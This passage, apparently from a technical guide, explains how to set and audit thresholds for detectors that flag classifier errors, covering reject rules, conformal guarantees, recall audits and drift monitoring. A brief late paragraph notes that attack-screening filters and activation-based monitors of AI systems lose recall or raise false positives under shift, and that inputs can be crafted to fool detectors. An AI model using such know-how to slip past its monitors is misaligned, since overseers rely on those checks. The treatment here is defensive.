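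SelfChecker's flags for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 had a precision of 78%, slightly above the 75% needed to break even. Some of the flags came from a narrow majority of layers. If fewer than 75% of those narrow-majority flags were correct, leaving them out would have raised accuracy further.

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derived the best rule for a classifier that may withhold its answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states this rule using a rejection cost *c*, with the cost of an error set to 1. The classifier should answer only if its highest class probability is above 1 − *c*, which is 80% when *c* is 0.2. This is the formula above applied to an action that removes every flagged error, breaks nothing and costs *c* per flag.

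Chow also found that, as the threshold changes, the slope of the curve relating errors to rejections equals the rejection threshold, as *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains. At a threshold of 20%, withholding another 100 answers removes about 20 errors. One error counts as much as five rejections at that threshold, so withholding these last 100 answers leaves the total loss unchanged.

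Chow's rule requires exact class probabilities, which nobody has in practice, as *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule doesn't give the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds help if a classifier is overconfident about some classes and not others. But each threshold then has to be set using the labelled errors from only one class, and labelled errors are usually scarce already.

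### When reviewers are short of time

A threshold of 5% is too low if it produces 2,000 flags and the reviewers can handle only 500. They should then check the 500 predictions with the highest error probabilities, which are the top two groups and half of the third. They would find 400 errors, with a precision of 80% and a recall of 50%. This raises the threshold from 5% to 60%, although the detector and the costs are the same. One more review would have a 60% chance of finding an error and would be worth 12 units, so the operator should be willing to pay far more for it than the current 1 unit.

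*Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends capping the share of cases withheld when nobody can quantify the loss from withholding a case but people can process only so many. Chow had already solved the problem in 1957, both for a known loss and for a cap. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) compares these two versions with a third, in which the operator sets a maximum error rate for the accepted answers and withholds as few as possible.

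If reviewers' time is capped and every error costs the same, the detector only needs to rank cases well, because reviewers work from the top of the list until their time runs out. If costs differ, they should rank cases by the probability of an error times its cost. For example, a prediction with a 10% chance of being a missed melanoma that costs 200 has an expected cost of 20. It should come before a prediction with a 60% chance of being a mild error that costs 5, which has an expected cost of 3.

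### Two thresholds

A system can also overwrite some flagged predictions and send others to a person. In the example this isn't worthwhile, because even if the detector were certain of an error, overwriting would gain 6.8 units on average (34% of 20), while a review would gain 19.

Overwriting makes sense if the replacements are better or the reviews more expensive. With a repair rate of 90%, a break rate of 100% and a review cost of 5 units, the best policy is to accept predictions with an error probability below 25%, send those between 25% and 83% to a reviewer, and overwrite the rest.

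Unequal costs also lead to two thresholds when a classifier chooses between two classes. Suppose a missed malignant lesion costs 20 units, a false alarm costs 2 and a doctor's opinion costs 1. The system should answer "benign" if the probability of malignancy is below 5%, answer "malignant" if it is above 50%, and refer the case to the doctor in between. If the costs are unknown, *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* suggests limiting the share of each class that the system may withhold. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) also uses two thresholds, but the first determines which inputs to accept and the second determines how many possible answers to list for each of them.

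### Why F1 and the Matthews correlation set the wrong threshold

Many researchers choose the threshold with the highest F1 score, as Xiao and colleagues did for the methods they compared with SelfChecker. Others prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient. Neither measure includes the costs or the repair rate, so the threshold stays the same whatever the operator does with the flags. The table applies both measures to the example.

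| Flagged groups | Precision | Recall | F1 | Matthews | Overwriting: total change | Review: total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 22.5% | 0.36 | 0.43 | +41 | +3,400 |
| 80% and above | 85% | 42.5% | 0.57 | 0.58 | +56 | +6,400 |
| 60% and above | 77% | 57.5% | 0.66 | 0.64 | +16 | +8,600 |
| 30% and above | 58% | 72.5% | 0.64 | 0.61 | −223 | +10,600 |
| 10% and above | 34% | 85% | 0.49 | 0.48 | −1,089 | +11,600 |

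Both scores are highest when the detector flags the top three groups. Three groups is too many for overwriting, where this threshold loses 40 of the 56 possible extra correct predictions, and too few for review, where it loses 3,000 units.

The arithmetic of F1 explains why. One more flag adds 1 to its denominator (all flags plus all errors) and, on average, 2q to its numerator (twice the caught errors), so it raises F1 if

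q > F1 / 2

The threshold that maximises F1 is half the highest F1 the detector can reach, so it depends on how good the detector is and not on how much harm a mistake does. Because F1 can't exceed 1, this threshold can't exceed 50%, which is too low for an overwriting step that needs 75%.

Ferrer shows that both scores also favour some detectors over others that make equally many mistakes. Suppose 500 of 1,000 predictions are wrong and three detectors each make 250 mistakes. If all the mistakes are false flags, F1 is 0.80. If half are false flags and half are missed errors, it is 0.75, and if all are missed errors, it is 0.67. F1 is higher for the detector that flags more, even though the extra flags are false. The Matthews correlation is 0.58 for the two one-sided detectors and 0.50 for the balanced one. Its formula shows why:

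Matthews = (recall − false-positive rate) × √{e(1 − e) / [s(1 − s)]}

Here *s* is the share of predictions that the detector flags. The square root grows as *s* moves away from one half, so a detector can score better just by flagging far more or far fewer than half of the predictions.

SelfChecker's results show that a detector can have a high F1 score and still not be useful. Of the ten classifiers, the two trained on CIFAR-100 had the highest F1 scores (85% and 82%), but overwriting their predictions reduced accuracy. Overwriting helped most for VGG-16 on MNIST, where F1 was 74%. Part of the reason is that F1, like precision, tends to rise with the base error rate.

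Several papers question whether common scores reflect the costs of a classifier's mistakes. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) notes that researchers have used F1 to evaluate tumour classifiers, although false positives and false negatives are both harmful in that setting. *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?* (2024) proposes a score that includes the ratio of the costs of the two kinds of mistake. *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) shows that the Matthews correlation doesn't match any way of assigning values to the four outcomes, whereas accuracy and recall do. Matching a set of values doesn't make a measure suitable, however, because recall matches one in which false flags carry no penalty and the best policy is to flag everything.

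An alternative is the expected cost itself. Ferrer recommends dividing it by the cost of the best fixed policy, such as never flagging or always flagging. A result above 1 means the operator would do better without the detector. In the example, the best threshold for overwriting gives 0.93 and the best one for review gives 0.44, so the detector is far more useful for review.

### Correctors with a guaranteed recall

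An operator may be unable to quantify the harm errors do but still need to guarantee that the detector catches most of them. *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees* (Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues, 2024) provides such a guarantee for detectors that use hidden layers. It follows on from the linear correctors of Gorban and colleagues, but its bounds don't depend on the number of dimensions or the distribution of the data.

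The method sets a separate threshold for each class that the classifier can predict:

1. Choose a function that turns the hidden-layer vector into one number, with low values for suspicious predictions.
2. Collect labelled errors in which the classifier predicted this class, and calculate the number for each.
3. Choose a target share Δ, such as 90%, and find the value below or at which that share of the errors falls.
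4. Reject any new prediction of this class whose number is at or below that value.

The detector catches a share Δ of the labelled errors by construction. To say something about new errors, the proof uses a theorem about samples. With *n* examples, the observed distribution of a number differs from the true one by at most ε everywhere, except with a probability of at most 2 exp(−2nε²). If M is the number of labelled errors for the class, the probability that the corrector rejects a new error is therefore at least

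(Δ − ε) × [1 − 2 exp(−2Mε²)]

for whichever ε between 0 and 1 makes this largest (if ε exceeds Δ, the bound is zero). The other bound concerns correct predictions. If a share *a* of N labelled correct predictions falls at or below the threshold, the probability that the corrector accepts a new correct prediction is at least

1 − a − ε − 2 exp(−2Nε²)

again for the best ε. If 30% of 500 labelled correct predictions fall below the threshold, for example, this guarantees that the corrector accepts at least 62% of new ones.

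An operator can calculate the first bound before training anything, because it depends only on Δ and the number of errors, but the bound is quite loose. The table compares the recall it guarantees when Δ is 90% with the recall a simpler argument guarantees for the same threshold.

| Labelled errors for the class | Bound of Tyukin and colleagues | Simpler argument |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 57% | 86% |
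| 50 | 67% | 88% |
| 200 | 78% | 90% |
| 500 | 82% | 90% |
| 5,000 | 87% | 90% |

The simpler argument uses only the order of the scores. With 50 labelled errors, the threshold is the 45th lowest score. A new error from the same source is equally likely to land in any of the 51 positions below, between or above those scores, so it falls below the threshold with a probability of 45/51, or 88%. This is compatible with Tyukin and colleagues' point that nobody can improve their sampling theorem without knowing more about the data, because the theorem covers the whole distribution at once and a threshold needs only one point of it.

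### The pottery test

Tyukin and colleagues tested their correctors on a network that identifies five forms of Roman pottery from photographs of broken pieces. The network was right on only about 371 of 887 test images (42%), mainly because it labelled most pieces as the fourth form. The correctors took the 512 numbers in a hidden layer, reduced them to 14 principal components, and combined those into a single number using Fisher's discriminant.

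They accepted 157 answers, of which 108 were right, so accuracy on the accepted answers rose to 69%. But they rejected the other 730. By the paper's figures, these included about 467 of the 516 errors (a recall of 91%) and about 263 of the 371 correct answers (a false-positive rate of 71%). Only 64% of the rejected answers were wrong, compared with the 58% expected from rejecting answers at random.

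Most of the correct answers lost to rejection came from one class, the fourth form. The target for that class was to reject 96% of the errors, and the corrector rejected 537 of 569 answers, including about 158 of the 173 correct ones. A guarantee on recall does not establish whether losing so many correct answers is worthwhile. If an archaeologist has to identify the rejected pieces, the system saves less than a fifth of the work.

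For two classes, the correctors accepted more errors than the bounds allow:

| Predicted class | Labelled errors used for the bound | Maximum share of errors accepted | Share accepted in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 39% | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 5 | 45 | 46% | 73% (11 of 15) |

Tyukin and colleagues attribute this to the small number of test errors. That is plausible for class 3. If the true share were 39%, a test with 12 errors would give a result at least this bad about one time in seven. The explanation is less plausible for class 5, where the chance is only about 3%.

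Another explanation is that the test broke one of the theorem's assumptions, as the paper acknowledges. The theorem requires that the function in step 1 not depend on the data that sets the threshold, but there were too few labelled examples to split between the two steps. A discriminant fitted to 45 errors will separate those errors better than new ones, which makes the threshold look stricter than it is. The published counts also don't quite match the algorithm. In class 5, the threshold should have let through 10 of the 45 labelled errors, but the paper reports 18.

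### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use the simpler argument from order. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, applies it to a detector that raises an alarm if a camera image shows fire or smoke. For an error detector, labelled errors would take the place of the fire images. The operator picks the largest acceptable miss rate α, sorts the *n* labelled errors from the least to the most suspicious, and sets the threshold at the score in place

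k = α × (n + 1), rounded down

The detector flags anything with a suspicion score at or above the threshold. A target miss rate of 5% requires at least 19 labelled errors, and a target of 1% requires at least 99. With fewer, the detector has to flag everything.

Sandireddy tested two fire detectors on 4,306 images. At the same fixed threshold of 0.5, one missed 17.3% of the fire and smoke images and the other missed 8.4%. Conformal thresholds met miss-rate targets of 10%, 5% and 1% on average for both detectors. Tightening the target from 5% to 1% raised false alarms from between 1.2% and 3.0% of the harmless images to between 6.7% and 21.9%. Some fires were so small or faint that the detector gave them a score of zero, and no useful threshold could catch those.

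A stricter target for missed images leads to more false alarms, even if nobody states the trade-off. For one of the detectors, moving from a 5% to a 1% target reduced missed images from 4.8% to 0.9% but raised false alarms from 2.3% to 9.2%. If one image in a thousand shows fire or smoke, that is about 1,800 extra false alarms for each extra detection. The stricter target makes sense only if missing such an image is at least 1,800 times as bad as a false alarm.

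The guarantee has two limits besides its assumption that new cases resemble the labelled ones. First, it holds only for the fire and smoke images as a whole. At the 5% target, the two detectors caught only about 92% and 91% of images with smoke alone, and easier images made up the difference. An error detector could likewise meet its overall target while missing most of the errors in one class.

Second, the guarantee holds only on average over possible sets of labelled errors. With 50 errors and a 5% target, there is a 28% chance that the chosen threshold will miss more than 5% of errors in use. An operator who wants to be 95% sure of meeting the target needs at least 59 labelled errors, and with exactly 59 has to set the threshold at the score of the least suspicious one. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) warns against the common shortcut of adjusting the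 threshold until the error rate on the labelled data looks low enough, which gives no guarantee.

### Guaranteeing other quantities

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method from misses to other losses, so an operator could count a missed cancer as 1 and a milder error as 0.1. The method picks the least cautious threshold for which

[n × average loss on the labelled cases + B] / (n + 1) ≤ α

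where B is the largest possible loss for one case. It assumes that the labelled and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The loss also has to stay the same or fall whenever the detector flags more. Missed errors meet this condition, but precision doesn't, because it can rise or fall as the threshold moves. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without the condition, the loss can be almost as large as possible despite the apparent guarantee.

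*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) relaxes the condition that the loss be monotonic. The new guarantee is weaker by an amount that depends on how much the loss changes when one labelled case is removed from the threshold calculation. A test on ImageNet aimed for 90% accuracy on the answers the classifier didn't withhold. With 1,000 labelled images, the correction for the weaker guarantee was only 0.6 percentage points. Accuracy was just below 90% without the correction and slightly above 90% with it. The size of the correction is an estimate, and Angelopoulos leaves for future work a proof that the estimate is reliable.

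*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) explains that related methods can guarantee a minimum expected precision. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) covers systems that leave cases between two thresholds undecided, and limits both kinds of error among the cases they decide. But a guaranteed precision is still an average, so in the earlier example, an operator who asked for at least 75% precision and as many flags as possible would overwrite all of the top three groups and lose most of the benefit.

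### Capping the loss of recall

Xi and colleagues learned their rules for GPS journeys with an algorithm that, for each class, tries to maximise the classifier's precision while lowering its recall by no more than a chosen amount ε. The classifier's recall falls only when the rules withdraw a correct label, so the cap limits false flags, whereas a conformal threshold like the one above limits missed errors.

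If the classifier labels N journeys as bus trips, with precision P and recall R, the rules may withdraw at most

ε × N × P / R

correct labels. In the earlier example with 1,000 bus labels, a cap of five percentage points would allow 50. The algorithm starts with no conditions. At each step it sets aside those that would break the cap, adds the one that brings the number of caught errors highest, and continues until none is left.

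The cap requires only a set of conditions and labelled journeys, not costs or error probabilities. But the algorithm ranks permitted conditions only by how many errors they catch, so it would choose one that withdraws 50 wrong and 45 correct labels before one that withdraws 48 wrong and 5 correct. The cap also holds only for the labelled journeys. The method doesn't account for chance, so the loss on new journeys could be larger, especially if the algorithm has searched through many conditions.

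To cap the rate of false flags on new cases too, an operator could apply the conformal argument to correct predictions instead of errors. With 1,000 held-out correct predictions, setting the threshold at the 20th most suspicious score would flag about 2% of new correct predictions on average. This guarantee is easier to get than one on missed errors, because any reasonably good classifier makes plenty of correct predictions.

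## Checking the detector in use without the right answers

An operator can measure a detector's precision by having someone check a sample of its flags. Measuring recall takes far more checking, because the missed errors are scattered among thousands of correct predictions. Some methods estimate both figures with few or no labels, but those that use none go wrong when the detector misses the same errors that the classifier makes confidently, so a small random audit is hard to replace.

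### What the flag rate doesn't show

The flag rate costs nothing to record. It depends on three quantities:

flag rate = base error rate × recall / precision

Suppose a classifier gets 1,000 of 10,000 predictions wrong each month. The detector flags 700, of which 560 are errors, so its precision is 80% and its recall is 56%. Then one month it flags 1,000. Two quite different changes could explain this:

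- The classifier got worse. It now makes about 1,550 errors, and the detector, working as well as before, catches about 870 of them and raises 130 false flags. Precision is 87%.
- The detector got worse. The classifier still makes 1,000 errors and the detector still catches 560, but false flags have risen from 140 to 440. Precision is 56%.

Overwriting flagged predictions helps more than it used to in the first case, but may do harm in the second. The operator can't tell the two cases apart by the number of flags, which is 1,000 in both.

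*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) uses the same formula for a detector of wrong labels in training data, and notes that a detector can be good at finding errors without being good at counting them. If nearly all flags are correct, the flag rate still gives a lower limit on the error rate. The paper's flags had an average precision of at least 93% on three image collections. For one network on CIFAR-10, they amounted to between 54% and 96% of the wrong labels. The limit can therefore be far below the actual error rate, especially when the errors involve similar classes. In a test with human labelling mistakes, the detector found 28% of those between closely related classes and 54% of the others.

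### A labelled audit

To find out what has changed, the operator needs the right answers for two random samples, one of flagged predictions and one of unflagged ones. The person who checks the predictions shouldn't know which were flagged, since a flag may lead them to look harder for a mistake.

By checking 100 of the 700 flags, the operator can estimate precision to within about 8 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Recall is much harder to estimate from a sample of unflagged predictions. The 9,300 unflagged predictions contain 440 errors, so checking 200 of them will turn up about nine. From those nine, the operator can conclude only that between 1.8% and 7.7% of unflagged predictions are wrong, or about 170 to 710 missed errors. Even if the operator knew that the detector had caught exactly 560 errors, its recall could be anywhere from 44% to 77%.

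Measuring recall to within 8 points would mean checking about 700 unflagged predictions, seven times as many checks as for precision. A better classifier increases the number of checks needed. For the earlier detector, which caught 120 of 200 errors in 10,000 predictions, measuring recall equally closely would take about 2,900.

The checker's mistakes also distort recall more than precision. If a checker wrongly marks 2% of correct predictions as errors, about 180 correct predictions are counted as missed errors on top of the 440 real ones, and the estimated recall falls from 56% to 48%. Among the flagged predictions, the same rate adds only about three false errors.

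Even a perfect audit result can leave a lot of doubt about a detector's recall if the audit includes few cases to find. *FinExam-10K* (2026) manually audited 90 exam questions to check an automatic labeller that marks questions with missing context. The labeller found all 23 such questions, but the 95% interval for its recall still starts at 85.7%.

Checking a larger share of suspicious cases can make better use of a limited number of labels, as long as the estimate is corrected for the uneven sampling. A case with five times the usual chance of selection counts one fifth as much. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine this weighting with sampling separately from groups of similar cases. They estimated a classifier's overall error rate, but the method would work equally well for estimating the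 error rate among unflagged cases.

For a digit classifier that was wrong 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen this way were as useful as about 900 random ones. For a CIFAR-10 classifier that was wrong 19% of the time, 200 labels were only as useful as about 330 random ones. On a small breast cancer dataset, weighting by suspicion alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but adding the groups made it do better. The method is weakest on errors the classifier makes with high confidence. These are unlikely to be selected, so the few that are selected count heavily and make the estimate unstable.

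### Should the cheaper measurement decide the balance?

Some teams favour precision over recall because they can measure only precision. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) describes a system that predicts failures of graphics processors in a computing cluster. Because each false alarm sets off costly work, its builders chose the threshold with the highest precision that still met a minimum recall on test data. For the system in use, they report precision but not recall because the total number of failures is confidential. They acknowledge that their result doesn't show how many failures the alerts catch.

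That is reasonable if the system overwrites predictions. Precision, the repair rate and the break rate determine whether overwriting helps, and the operator can measure all three on flagged cases. The errors the detector misses are no worse than they would be without it.

Checking only flagged predictions isn't reasonable if people rely on the unflagged ones being right, as in a clinic where doctors look only at flagged diagnoses. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes an economics study in which a language model marked job adverts as remote or not. A researcher who read a sample of the adverts marked "remote" would have found the label almost always right and stopped there. The errors that damaged the study were the remote jobs the model had missed, which were not in that sample.

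An operator can choose a sensible threshold without knowing recall by checking cases just below the current threshold. In the earlier review example, where the break-even point was 5%, finding 15 errors among 100 such cases would show that the threshold should be lower, however many errors lie elsewhere. The effort of measuring recall is therefore a poor reason to choose a strict threshold. But recall is needed to judge how much risk remains, so an operator who hasn't measured it has good reason not to promise a particular level of safety.

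### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) reports that teams mostly monitor a model's performance by comparing its predictions with correct labels, and use uncertainty scores or auxiliary models when they have no labels.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced a simple method of this kind, average thresholded confidence (ATC). The operator uses labelled held-out data to set a confidence threshold so that the share of predictions below it equals the classifier's error rate. If the classifier is wrong on 10% of that data, the threshold is set so that 10% of the predictions fall below it. If 18% of new predictions fall below the same threshold, the estimated error rate on the new data is 18%.

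The estimated error rate can be accurate even if the threshold separates right from wrong predictions poorly. On the held-out data, exactly as many correct predictions fall below the threshold as errors fall above it, so the two kinds of mistake cancel out. The estimate stays accurate on new data only if they still cancel out. New inputs that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence add errors above the threshold, which makes the estimated error rate too low.

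In tests by Garg and colleagues, ATC's estimates were off by an average of 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points on most collections. When the new images showed kinds of animals or objects missing from the training data, the better version of ATC was off by 7 to 18 points. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) later reported an average error of about 8.5 points for ATC over 18 groups of tests. These tests included networks at several stages of training, which may be why ATC did worse. That average is nearly as large as the whole error rate in the example above.

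Li and colleagues' method also uses an outside model, trained on other data, that is less likely to make the same mistakes as the classifier. On natural variants of CIFAR-10, the method's average error was 2 points, compared with 12 for ATC. But over all the tests it averaged 6.5 points, barely better than the 6.7 of the best existing method.

Garg and colleagues prove that no label-free method can work for every kind of change. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) illustrates why with a case in which the inputs stay the same but some of the correct labels change at random. The classifier's confidence, activations and flags don't change either, but its error rate rises. Something similar would happen if a hospital started to count borderline lesions as malignant.

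Estimating recall from a detector's scores is especially risky. If the scores are accurate error probabilities, precision is the average score of the flagged predictions, and recall is the sum of their scores divided by the sum of all scores. In the earlier review example, 2,000 flags contained 680 errors and the other 8,000 predictions had an error probability of 1.5%, which gives 120 missed errors and a recall of 85%. If 4.5% of those 8,000 were actually wrong, there would be 360 missed errors and recall would be 65%, but the estimate from the scores would still be 85%.

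### Comparing several detectors

Another approach is to run several detectors and fit a latent-class model to how often they agree. The model treats whether each prediction is correct as unknown, and estimates the classifier's error rate along with each detector's recall and false-positive rate. The basic version assumes that the detectors make mistakes independently.

For example, suppose two detectors never raise false flags. Detector A catches 560 errors and detector B catches 500, with 280 in common. B's 500 errors serve as a sample of all errors, and A caught 280 of them, so A's recall should be about 56%. If A's 560 errors are about 56% of the total, there should be about 1,000 errors in all. The same idea works with false flags, but the calculation then needs at least three detectors.

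Now suppose the detectors share blind spots, so that they catch 400 errors in common. A has then caught 80% of the errors B caught, and the estimated total is only 700. That is 300 too low, which makes A's recall look much higher than it is.

Detectors that use the same hidden layer are likely to have this problem. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that medical tests can have it too, because two tests may measure the same substance in the blood. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) simulated such tests in *Latent Class Log-Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* and found that allowing for the right dependencies improved the estimates substantially. But they note that the usual statistical checks can't reliably show which tests depend on each other.

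Zhang and Martinez (2025) measured how large this problem can be in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*. Each of seven language models judged ten times whether each answer was correct. Because the repeated judgments came from the same model rather than from different detectors, strong dependence was likely. On the main set of questions, ten judgments held no more information than one or two independent ones. The standard latent-class model underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings, and its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers never contained the true value.

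A version that allows for the dependence did much better on the main set, where its intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time. But the intervals were 53 percentage points wide on average, too wide to be very useful. Labelling five to seven items helped more, cutting the error in the estimated share of right answers from 29 percentage points to 3 when a model could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Zhang and Martinez chose those items to have the same mix of right and wrong answers as the whole set, so a random sample would help less.

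Checking whether detectors agree also can't reveal the errors that all of them miss. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) makes this point about panels of language-model judges, where a wrong verdict can go unnoticed because most of the judges share it.

### Adding a few labels

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) proposed a safer combination in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. It takes a cheap estimate from all the data and uses a small random sample of labels to correct it:

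error rate = average proxy on unlabelled cases + average of (truth − proxy) on labelled cases

Here the proxy can be the flag, counted as 1 for a flag and 0 for none, and the truth is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Suppose the detector flags 7% of the unlabelled predictions. The operator labels 300 other predictions, chosen at random, and finds that 30 of them are wrong and that the detector flagged 21 of the 300. The correction is (30 − 21)/300, or 3 percentage points, and adding it to the 7% flag rate gives an estimated error rate of 10%. Recall is then the precision times the flag rate, divided by the error rate.

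With a refinement that gives the proxy less weight when it is less informative, the 300 labels in this example would be as useful as about 500 labels alone. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) describes a case study in which a language model judged whether an AI assistant's behaviour was risky. The model overestimated the share of risky conversations by 13 percentage points, but combining its judgments with 100 expert labels worked as well as using 143 to 157 expert labels alone.

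Shared blind spots make this method less efficient but don't bias it, because a random labelled sample contains, on average, the true proportion of confident errors, whether or not the detector flags them. The method fails if the labelled cases differ from the rest, for example because the operator labelled them last year or chose only flagged cases. As a rule of thumb, it needs at least 50 labels per batch, and far more if errors are rare. If 1% of predictions are wrong, a random sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of containing no errors.

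Checking every week also makes false alarms likely. If each check has a 5% chance of one, there is a 93% chance of at least one in a year. Merad and colleagues' monitor uses wider limits that keep the total chance of a false alarm low, however often the operator looks. But it averages over the whole history, so a long good record delays the alarm when things go wrong. Using only recent batches makes it react faster.

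### When the inputs change

Distribution shift can change the classifier's error rate, the detector's recall and its false-positive rate, separately or together. The table starts from the same 10,000 predictions and shows some possible combinations of these changes.

| What changes | Flags | Precision | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 700 | 80% | 440 |
| Error rate doubles | 1,244 | 90% | 880 |
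| Recall halves | 420 | 67% | 720 |
| False-positive rate triples | 980 | 57% | 440 |
| Error rate doubles and recall halves | 684 | 82% | 1,440 |

The last row shows the most dangerous case. The flag rate and precision look normal, but the number of missed errors has more than tripled. This could happen if a new kind of input arrives that the classifier gets wrong with confidence. An audit of 200 unflagged cases would then find about 31 errors instead of nine. An audit of that size measures recall poorly, but it is large enough to reveal a change like this, so an operator should keep auditing even when the threshold depends only on precision.

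Different detectors fail in different ways. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested filters that screen text for attacks on AI systems. On text from one new field, one filter's recall collapsed while its false-positive rate stayed low. A second filter kept its recall in that field but wrongly blocked much more harmless text in another. A single F1 score hid both problems. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that detectors using a model's internal activations have the same weakness, since a threshold set on a tidy test collection may give a very different false-positive rate on real users' messages. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) notes that after a large shift in the data, even a threshold set with a statistical guarantee can withhold a larger share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones.

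According to the first theorem of Shakarian and colleagues, a rule whose flags are right 60% of the time is useful for withdrawing predictions of a class as long as the classifier is wrong on fewer than 60% of its predictions of that class. They suggest that rules based on contradictory labels are likely to keep working when the data changes, but a threshold on hidden-layer activations has no such logical basis.

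Alarms that compare new inputs with old ones need no labels. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) detected a shift in 694 of 800 tests, with false-alarm rates of 2% to 10%. Many shifts are harmless, so *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes a test for shifts that make the classifier worse, with a proven limit on false alarms. But *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out that such alarms can't measure how much accuracy has fallen. Operators can best use them to decide when to run an extra audit.

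People can also design inputs that mislead both the classifier and the detector. Recall on ordinary errors doesn't predict recall on these, and a random audit is unlikely to include any if they are rare. If someone could gain from an undetected error, the operator needs separate tests and other safeguards.

### Working rules

The system should record the classifier's original prediction before overwriting it, along with the detector's score, the replacement and the version of each model. Without the original, nobody can tell whether the replacement fixed an error or introduced one. The replacements could also end up in the training data for the next detector, which would then learn from the system's mistakes as well as the classifier's.

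The system should also leave a random share of flagged cases uncorrected where that is safe. This may be unnecessary for a simple label, because a checker who finds the right answer can compare it with the recorded predictions from before and after correction. It matters when a correction changes what happens next. If the system interrupts a robot or an agent, for example, nobody can see how the task would otherwise have ended. Leaving some cases uncorrected often loses few correct predictions. With a precision of 80%, a repair rate of 34% and a break rate of 100%, leaving 70 of 700 flags uncorrected gives about five fewer correct predictions than correcting them all. In medicine, where even five could be too many, the system can record its proposed corrections without applying them while doctors decide as usual.

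The operator should decide in advance what each finding will lead to:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Corrections break more predictions than they repair | Switch overwriting off and send the flags to a person |
| Flags just above the threshold don't break even, but higher ones do | Raise the threshold |
| Cases just below the threshold would be worth acting on | Lower the threshold |
| High-scoring predictions are hardly more often wrong than low-scoring ones | Retrain the detector on recent errors |
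| The classifier makes more errors, but the detector's rates are unchanged | Retrain the classifier |
| A shift alarm goes off | Run an extra audit, and pause overwriting if a new error could do serious harm |
| Developers replace or retrain the classifier | Keep overwriting off until they have retrained and tested the detector |

The last rule applies even if the new classifier is more accurate. Its hidden layers will have changed, and better training can make errors harder to find. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, a method of mixing training images made a classifier slightly more accurate and better at spotting unfamiliar inputs, but on familiar inputs its confidence became worse at separating its errors from its correct answers.

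Simple statistics are enough to track audit results over time. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) describes a system that reuses stored answers for similar questions. Retraining had failed for one company because the share of borderline matches that were correct had changed. A test that compared each new batch of labels with the original share could detect this change, and it raised no false alarm for a second company. Small audits limit what such tests can detect. For example, a fall from 80 to 68 correct flags out of 100 is just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

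It also takes more checks to tell whether precision is above break-even when the two are close. If overwriting needs a precision of 75% and an audit of 100 flags finds 80%, the true figure could be anywhere from 72% to 88%. Ruling out 75% would take about 250 checks, or about 350 if the operator counts repairs and breaks directly, which also tests the repair rate. Overwriting should stay off until then, since a correction that takes hundreds of checks to show any benefit can't be helping much.
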